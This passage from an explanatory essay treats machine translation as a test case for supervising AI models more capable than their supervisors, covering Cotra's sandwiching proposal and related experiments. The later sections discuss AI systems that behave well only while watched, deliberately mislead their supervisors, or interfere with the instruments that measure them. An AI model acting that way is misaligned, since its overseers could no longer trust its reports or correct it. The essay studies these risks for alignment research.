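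The prior can also be wrong in a more damaging way. If whales say things that would be absurd in English, an English language model may assign the mermaid's translations a low probability, and the learner will choose a translator that produces more familiar statements. The theorems also show only that enough text contains the information needed to find a good translator, not that any computer could find it in a reasonable time.

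### Testing the idea on languages that people can check

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), Levy, Paradise and colleagues tried unsupervised translation on languages that AI agents had invented. One agent saw a photograph and sent another agent a message of six symbols from an alphabet of 64. The second agent then had to pick out the photograph from ten. In the version of this game that gave the best translations, the second agent chose correctly 78% of the time. The researchers then trained a translation system on the messages and on English captions, without matching messages to captions.

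The translations had BLEU scores of 6.1 to 9.2 out of 100, depending on the game, against 0.07 for random messages. These scores come from comparing each translation with five human captions of the same photograph and keeping the best result. This is a rough standard, since a caption may mention things that the message doesn't. The translations generally named the main objects in the picture but got the details wrong. A program that measures how well a text matches an image, without using captions, gave the best set of translations 0.191 and the random baseline 0.151.

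This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than translating whale communication, because the messages and captions described the same kind of pictures. The results also only partly support the theory. Translation worked best when the photographs in a game came from different categories, but worst in the game whose messages used the most symbols and were the least predictable. Levy and colleagues think such variety may make messages harder to translate. The theory concerns a different kind of complexity, many closely connected facts, which the experiment didn't measure.

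Paradise and colleagues tested ShufflEval, a way to evaluate translators from their English output alone. The translator works on one segment at a time, such as a paragraph or one animal's turn in an exchange, without seeing the others. A language model then compares the translated segments in their original order with the same segments shuffled, and picks the order that reads more naturally. A translator that invents every segment should score about 0.5, because its inventions fit together equally well in any order.

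Fifteen language models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten low-resource languages. As a standard, GPT-4 scored each translation against the English article on the same subject. The correlation between the method's scores and GPT-4's was 0.54 for single articles and 0.96 for the models' averages. For ten languages that GPT-5 had invented, the correlation for the models' averages was 0.78. The method therefore seems much better at ranking translators than at checking a single translation.

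These experiments test the evaluation, not whether an unknown language can be translated. For the invented languages, the prompt gave the translators a full description of the language. GPT-5 was one of the 15 translators and also judged the order of the segments. The English articles weren't direct translations of the originals.

ShufflEval can also fail a perfect translator. If cows only repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", the order makes no difference, and the score stays near 0.5. A bad translator can pass if, for example, every segment begins with a number. A translator that gets only the numbers right may then score perfectly, though Paradise and colleagues point out that anyone reading the output would notice. But nobody would notice if a translator consistently swapped "left" and "right", and the swap wouldn't affect the score because the order of the conversation would be just as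 clear.

### Prediction without a judge

If a translation is correct because actual skilled translators accept it, a translation from Klingon is neither correct nor incorrect, because no skilled Klingon translators exist. English speakers can say which version they prefer, but they are approving only the English. The production definition also depends on translators who don't exist.

When nobody knows both languages, both definitions can still refer to a hypothetical bilingual. Goldwasser and colleagues in effect use the production definition with an imaginary translator, a mermaid, since they count an error whenever the output differs from hers. They also allow a softer measure for differences in wording that hardly change the meaning. But nobody can ask the mermaid, and describing her brings back the question of what "skilled" means. She has to be fluent in whale, and a mermaid who mixed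 up the calls for "left" and "right" wouldn't be, because whales don't use the calls that way.

An independent criterion refers directly to how speakers use their words, at least where that use settles what the words mean, and Quine thought it didn't always do so. If translating "qapla" as "great success" helps people predict thousands of unseen Klingon passages, the best explanation is usually that the word means something close to that. This evidence doesn't depend on a rater's approval, so a rater's ignorance of Klingon can't distort it in the way that ignorance of *constipado* distorts ratings.

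Good prediction can't be what makes a translation correct. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that when the translations as a whole closely match the prior, predictions can be accurate whether or not the translations are right. They imagine two beings who communicate through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural. If good prediction defined correctness, that translator would count as correct.

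A translator that swaps "left" and "right" could do well on every Klingon text ever written, but the mistake may still show up outside the text, for example when someone uses it to tell a Klingon pilot to turn left and the ship turns right. Paradise and colleagues argue that recordings can replace most experiments with live animals in the early stages. By their calculation, if a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, a quarter of the budget buys a translator that is worse by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, that scale measures how well translations fit the available observations, and the researchers accept that fine distinctions may require interaction.

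## Translation as a test case for supervising more capable models

Nobody could check whether a person using Christiano's helper had judged Klingon translations correctly. Researchers can check this for English and French by having people who don't know French supervise a translation model, then asking bilingual people how good the result is.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funding organization Open Philanthropy, proposed experiments of this kind as practice for supervising AI systems more capable than almost everyone at almost everything. She expected that people would eventually have to supervise such systems. Until then, researchers could work with what she called narrowly superhuman models, which can outperform some group of people at a particular task.

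She was most interested in models that were capable of better answers than they gave. Her main example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It had processed a great deal of text about illness, but when asked for health advice, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. She wanted to know how people could get the model's best advice, and how they could tell that they had, when the model was more capable than they were on questions about illness.

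### Supervisors below and above the model

Her proposed method is sandwiching, which places the model between a group of people less capable than it is and a group more capable. One of her examples is translation:

1. People fluent in English and French train a language model to translate, by demonstrating good translations and giving feedback on the model's own.
2. Researchers start again with the same language model and a different group of supervisors. These people are fluent in one of the languages and barely know the other, or know none of it and have only a dictionary.
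3. The researchers look for ways to help the second group until its model translates as well as the first group's.

Cotra expected help for the supervisors to combine several methods. Other models could explain difficult terms, many people could each take a small part of the problem, and the model could justify its choices in language the supervisors understand. Researchers could also train the supervisors and separate their good judgments from their mistakes. Supervisors who don't know *constipado* might look it up, ask the model why it wrote "cold", and check its explanation against other sentences that contain the word.

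The bilingual people must not help train the second model. When a reader stressed this, Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized it more. A bilingual person's list of misleading Spanish words would fix the translation of "Estoy constipado", but it would give the less capable group knowledge they are supposed to manage without. Cotra also wanted methods that work for other subjects and would not need much more human labour if the model were 100 times bigger.

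One way to measure success is the share of the gap that the help closes:

share closed = (with help − without help) / (experts − without help)

Suppose bilingual supervisors produce a model that translates 90% of sentences correctly, while supervisors who know only one language produce one that gets 60% right without help and 81% with it. The help closes 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap.

The first group's model is meant to show what it can do under good supervision, but it can set the standard too high. If it learned what *constipado* means in Madrid only from the bilingual group's demonstrations, the second group can't elicit that meaning from a model trained without them.

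The design uses both groups' judgment only as evidence of a correct translation, since the bilingual people would have nothing to check if human judgment defined correctness. Another reader pointed out that experts and ordinary people can disagree on moral questions without either being mistaken. They can also disagree this way about the style of a translation, but if they disagree about a price stated in the text, at least one of them is wrong. A translation experiment should therefore score errors of meaning separately from style, or it may count the less capable group's taste as a failure of supervision.

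### Why the test needs a task without a reliable score

Go is a poor subject for this kind of experiment, although DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero plays it better than any human. A computer can determine who won a game, and training on wins and losses is enough to produce excellent play. Cotra wanted tasks for which no such signal is good enough. She wrote that a task is probably unsuitable if a model can become superhuman at it without any human demonstrations or feedback.

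Translation can serve as a test case even if an independent criterion of correctness exists, as long as no program can apply that criterion reliably. Neither round-trip translation nor learned metrics can do so. If a program could reliably compute whether an English sentence means the same as a Spanish one, a developer would train on its output, supervisors who know no Spanish would have nothing to do, and the experiment would no longer test human supervision.

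Some translation errors are too easy to catch to be much of a test of the supervisors. A program can often compare prices or detect that a supposedly Kazakh text is in Russian.

Cotra also thought there shouldn't be an existing data set that demonstrates the right answers, but her example fits this condition poorly. English and French have an enormous amount of parallel text, and a language model has probably read much of it before either group begins. The second group would then be drawing on the work of thousands of bilingual people. The experiment with mixed-language documents showed that even a small amount of parallel text in the training data has a large effect on translation.

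Researchers could choose a language with almost no parallel text, such as Kalamang, but then they would struggle to find the more capable group. The shortage of bilingual people that keeps such a language out of the training data also leaves few people to check the translations. As a compromise, researchers might remove the parallel text for a well-known language pair and train a model from scratch, but this would be expensive.

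Cotra noted that Lample and colleagues had done something similar to her translation example when they trained systems without parallel text. But they used no human feedback, so their work tested what systems can learn from text alone, not how well people can supervise.

### Judging Spanish without reading it

Nobody appears to have published the full experiment for translation, in which both groups train the same model and bilingual people compare the results. The closest studies cover one part of it, where people judge translations into a language they can't read.

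*Should I Share this Translation?* asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine a neighbour who reads only Spanish. They saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19, each with a Spanish translation, and decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual person's review. They then decided again with one of four aids:

- coloured highlights on probable errors in the Spanish, from the learned metric XCOMET-XXL
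- a short assessment of the translation by a language model, Llama 3
- a back-translation into English by Google Translate
- a table of AskQE's questions and its two sets of answers

The answer key was the majority verdict of five bilingual people. They judged ten translations good enough and ten not, mostly because the researchers had altered the meaning. One participant failed the attention checks, which left 18 people and 360 pairs of decisions for each aid.

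| Aid | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 52 | 36 | 13 |
| Explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 69 | 48 | 16 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 68 | 26 | 28 |
| Questions and answers | 65.9 | 76.5 | 68 | 28 | 31 |

The last column applies the formula above, with the answer key's 100% as the expert score. That is a little harsh, because the five bilingual people agreed on the good translations but split about four to one on the bad ones, so a typical bilingual person would have scored about 90%. With 90% as the expert score, the question tables closed 44% of the gap.

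The improvement with highlights was not statistically significant. One participant complained that a highlight is useless if it doesn't show what the Spanish word means. The language model's explanations corrected as many wrong decisions as the back-translations and the tables did, but they also led people to reverse far more correct ones. Participants didn't seem to notice, since they gave the explanations the same average helpfulness rating as the other two, 4.39 out of 5.

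A likely reason is that supervisors can only accept or reject an explanation that says the Spanish is accurate, whereas they can compare "400 euros" in a back-translation with "40 euros" in the original. For sandwiching, this favours giving supervisors something to check over simply asking the model to justify its answer.

Even with the best aid, the question tables, people accepted 31% of the bad translations, along with 85% of the good ones. Everyone judged each translation twice, but no group judged them twice without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering.

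### Discharge instructions in Chinese

Real machine errors are harder to study than planted ones. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) used 28 sentences from instructions that a San Francisco hospital gave patients leaving its emergency department. Google Translate translated them into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and rated how dangerous each one would be to a patient who relied on it.

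Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese then decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. After a round without help, 35 of them saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw one of three labels for each translation, based on a quality-estimation score. The labels ranged from a consistent meaning to one with significant parts missing. Four of the 14 translations with the best label were inadequate.

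The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, averaged over all sentences. A right decision adds c/5 and a wrong one subtracts c/5, where c is the physician's confidence from 1 to 5. With the quality labels, the score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 (apparently in percent), a statistically significant increase. With back-translations, it rose only from 7.9 to 8.6.

This measure can rise without any better decisions. For someone who makes a share a of decisions correctly, always with the same confidence c, it comes to

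(2a − 1) × c/5

A physician who is right 60% of the time scores 12% with a confidence of 3 and 20% with a confidence of 5. The gain from the quality labels is about as large as the difference between those scores. It probably reflects both better decisions and greater confidence, but we can't tell from the average alone how much each contributed.

Back-translations did much better on dangerous errors. The table gives the percentage of physicians who made the right decision on some of the sentences.

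| English sentence | Risk from the translation | With back-translation (%) | With quality label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three medicines | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94 | 53 |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91 | 37 |
| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
| Warning against certain painkillers | Mild | 31 | 23 |

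The physicians with quality labels did better on adequate translations, so back-translation brought no overall gain. A correct translation can come back in odd English, which gives a cautious physician a reason to withhold it. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids. In a later survey, physicians who had used the labels rated their confidence in using them at work at 2.6 out of 5. Those who had used Google Translate with back-translations rated their confidence in it at 1.6, although they had caught more of the serious errors.

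### More confidence, similar translations

In both studies, people could only accept or reject an existing translation. People writing in a language they don't know can also rephrase the original until the translation looks right. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had 52 English speakers use machine translation to write requests in Czech or Estonian on web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. Different versions of the software offered back-translations, highlights on doubtful words, suggested paraphrases, or some combination of these. Native speakers rated the results.

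Back-translation raised people's confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but quality hardly changed. The average quality rating was between 4.19 and 4.26 out of 5 in the versions with back-translation, and between 4.12 and 4.17 in the versions that offered only other aids. Paraphrases also made people more confident, but had either no effect on quality or a slightly negative one. Across the experiment, the correlation between a writer's confidence and the quality of the translation was only 0.14.

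Rephrasing sometimes worked. One person entered "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation meant that the son was being taught an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. But most translations were good from the start, so the aids had little to improve. This may be why back-translation looks useless here but useful for the Spanish sentences, half of which contained a serious fault.

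None of the three studies trains a model on the aided judgments, which is the central step in sandwiching. Most of the physicians made the wrong decision on the painkiller warning with either aid, which suggests that a model trained on their ratings would learn the mistake.

The aids would also break Cotra's rule about experts. Google Translate and learned metrics both depend on bilingual people's work, so an English speaker who uses them relies on experts indirectly. That is sensible for a hospital, but it doesn't show how to supervise a model when no such experts exist.

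### Experiments on other tasks

Researchers have come closer to the full design in other subjects. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave people difficult multiple-choice questions, some on specialist subjects and some about long stories that they had little time to read. The participants could discuss the questions with a language model that was often wrong. They did considerably better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. Answer keys took the place of the experts. As in the translation studies, the researchers measured people's answers but did not train the model on them.

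Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did train on weak supervision in 2023, but the supervision came from a small model instead of people. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. They measured success with the same formula as above, which they called "performance gap recovered".

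The large models usually did better than the small ones that had supervised them, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. On language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 when the training method encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. Results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where the large models typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Of the tasks tested, this one is the most like learning to rate translations.

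A translation version of the experiment would train a strong model on the verdicts of people with a year of school Spanish. If their errors are scattered, the model can learn the general pattern and ignore them. If nearly all of them reject "I have a cold", the model can learn that error as part of the pattern. Burns and colleagues warned that human errors may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors. They also worried that their large models' original training data had included examples of people performing similar tasks. Parallel text creates the same difficulty for English and French.

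In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues left out the supervisors altogether. In their method, called unsupervised elicitation, a model labels a set of examples itself, and a search looks for the labels that fit together best. Slightly simplified, it maximizes

α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and α is a weight. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The second part penalizes labels that can't all be true, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct. In tests of mathematics and truthfulness, training on the resulting labels worked about as well as training on correct labels, and better than training on labels from crowd workers.

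For translation, the examples could be pairs of sentences labeled "correct" or "wrong". A model that has read a lot of text from Spain might label "I have a cold" correctly without human help. But consistent errors also fit together well. If the model swaps *martes* and *miércoles* everywhere, each mistaken label helps to predict the others. Wen and colleagues also found that the method can't bring out a distinction that isn't already salient to the model, such as one person's arbitrary preference.

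The 2026 results from the Last Translation Benchmark give some reason for caution about translation in particular, because models gained far less from verification rules they wrote themselves than from rules written by people. But writing rules is a much simpler technique than the one Wen and colleagues used, so models may gain more from a better method.

### What Yudkowsky and Hubinger objected to

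Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Both were fairly sympathetic but would have emphasized other points.

Yudkowsky thought the central problem was that nobody knows what a model like GPT-3 is thinking. He had more hope for research that finds the medical knowledge inside the model and gets the model to use it than for research that applies pressure from outside. In the translation case, this would mean finding where the model represents the Madrid sense of *constipado* and checking whether it used that sense. Better feedback from supervisors can improve the translation without showing whether the model used that sense. Cotra replied that her proposal allowed for both kinds of work, and that an advantage of sandwiching is that researchers can easily tell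 whether they have made progress.

He did see a use for sandwiching. Researchers could look for a method that stops a model from fooling people who are easy to fool, while people who are harder to fool can still check the results. He added that this works only if the researchers don't try too many times. A team might test 50 ways of helping people who know no French, ask bilingual people to score each one, and keep the best. Because the team used their scores to choose the method, some of its success may be luck with the test sentences. The team would need to test it on new sentences, and ideally a new language pair, to find out.

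Hubinger worried that a practical task would draw researchers into engineering with no wider use. A translation team could spend a year on glossaries and spelling and learn nothing useful for supervising a model that gives legal advice. He would have preferred to ask researchers directly to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra answered that researchers given that goal would work on errors people can already see, while she wanted them to work where the model knows more than its supervisors. She regarded usefulness only as a sign that the task was hard enough. Hubinger found the point about harder cases persuasive but still expected a lot of wasted product work.

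A more pessimistic reader thought it 80% likely that solving sandwiching in a way that carries over to other subjects would require major theoretical progress. The reader argued that people have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner who hires a lawyer usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who knows the law. An author who can't read a translation of her own book is in the same position, and the usual remedy is to ask another translator.

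One reply was that the owner could study law for a year, and that AI assistance might provide the equivalent of that much thought at a reasonable cost. For translation, this reply comes close to assuming an expert supervisor, because a supervisor who studies French for long enough becomes bilingual. That counts as a way to supervise the model if the supervisor can learn French from the model and ordinary French text, but not if they need a French teacher, because that brings in an expert.

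### When nobody is left to check

Sandwiching requires a group that translates better than the model, so it no longer works once a system outperforms every available translator. Even before then, hurried experts don't check translations reliably, as the Russian ratings showed.

Cotra expected that most of the research could be done before this happens. If a way of helping supervisors has worked for people at several levels of ability and in several subjects, she saw no particular reason for it to stop working when the model moves from slightly below the best people to slightly above them. Yudkowsky wanted such a claim hedged very carefully. A method that works under a little optimization on familiar texts may fail under much more optimization or when the texts change. A translation method that had succeeded for beginners, intermediate learners and certified translators would still be more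 likely to keep working than one that had succeeded only for beginners.

She also suggested giving the same help to experts and to ordinary people. If the help is good enough, the two groups should train models that behave alike. This check doesn't require anyone who is better than the model. But it can be misleading, because groups that rely on the same faulty help will make the same mistakes. For example, if the model explains a rare word incorrectly and neither group can tell, their models will match and both will be wrong.

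Another option is to wait and judge a model's output by its results. Cotra's example was a model that picks stocks, whose advice researchers can compare with prices a year later. A few translations have results of this kind, as when an error leads a patient to take the wrong dose or a ship to turn the wrong way. Most don't, and nobody is likely to find out that a novel lost an irony in translation. Cotra was also uneasy about relying on results in the long run, because a sufficiently capable system could interfere with the instruments that measure them.

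### Honest mistakes and misleading ones

The most serious doubt is whether translation errors resemble the failures that worry people about advanced AI. Today's systems write "I am constipated" because they have learned the wrong thing, or have learned the right thing but not used it. They don't appear to be trying to mislead the reader. A future model might behave well during training only because it is supervised, and supervisors who can catch careless errors might be bad at detecting this.

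Cotra conceded that her projects were not designed for this case and said she was very uncertain how much they would help with it. She gave several reasons to pursue them anyway. Few other kinds of research addressed deliberate deception directly, and it wasn't clear that those would succeed. She expected milder forms of deception to appear before the full-blown kind, and people with experience supervising strong models would be well placed to study them. She also thought a significant part of the total risk came from more ordinary failures.

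Translation can test quite well for a kind of error that falls between honest mistakes and deliberate ones. Suppose a model makes many different mistakes, all of them innocent, and supervisors who know no Spanish reject the ones they can see. Training removes those and keeps the rest. After enough rounds, the remaining errors are fluent, plausible and consistent with whatever aid the supervisors use, although the model never set out to mislead anyone. Bilingual people could measure this by counting errors before and after training and noting which ones the supervisors had been able to see. If the visible errors fell by 90% and the invisible ones didn't fall at all, the supervisors would have good reason to be more satisfied with the model, but their satisfaction would be weaker evidence that its translations were correct.
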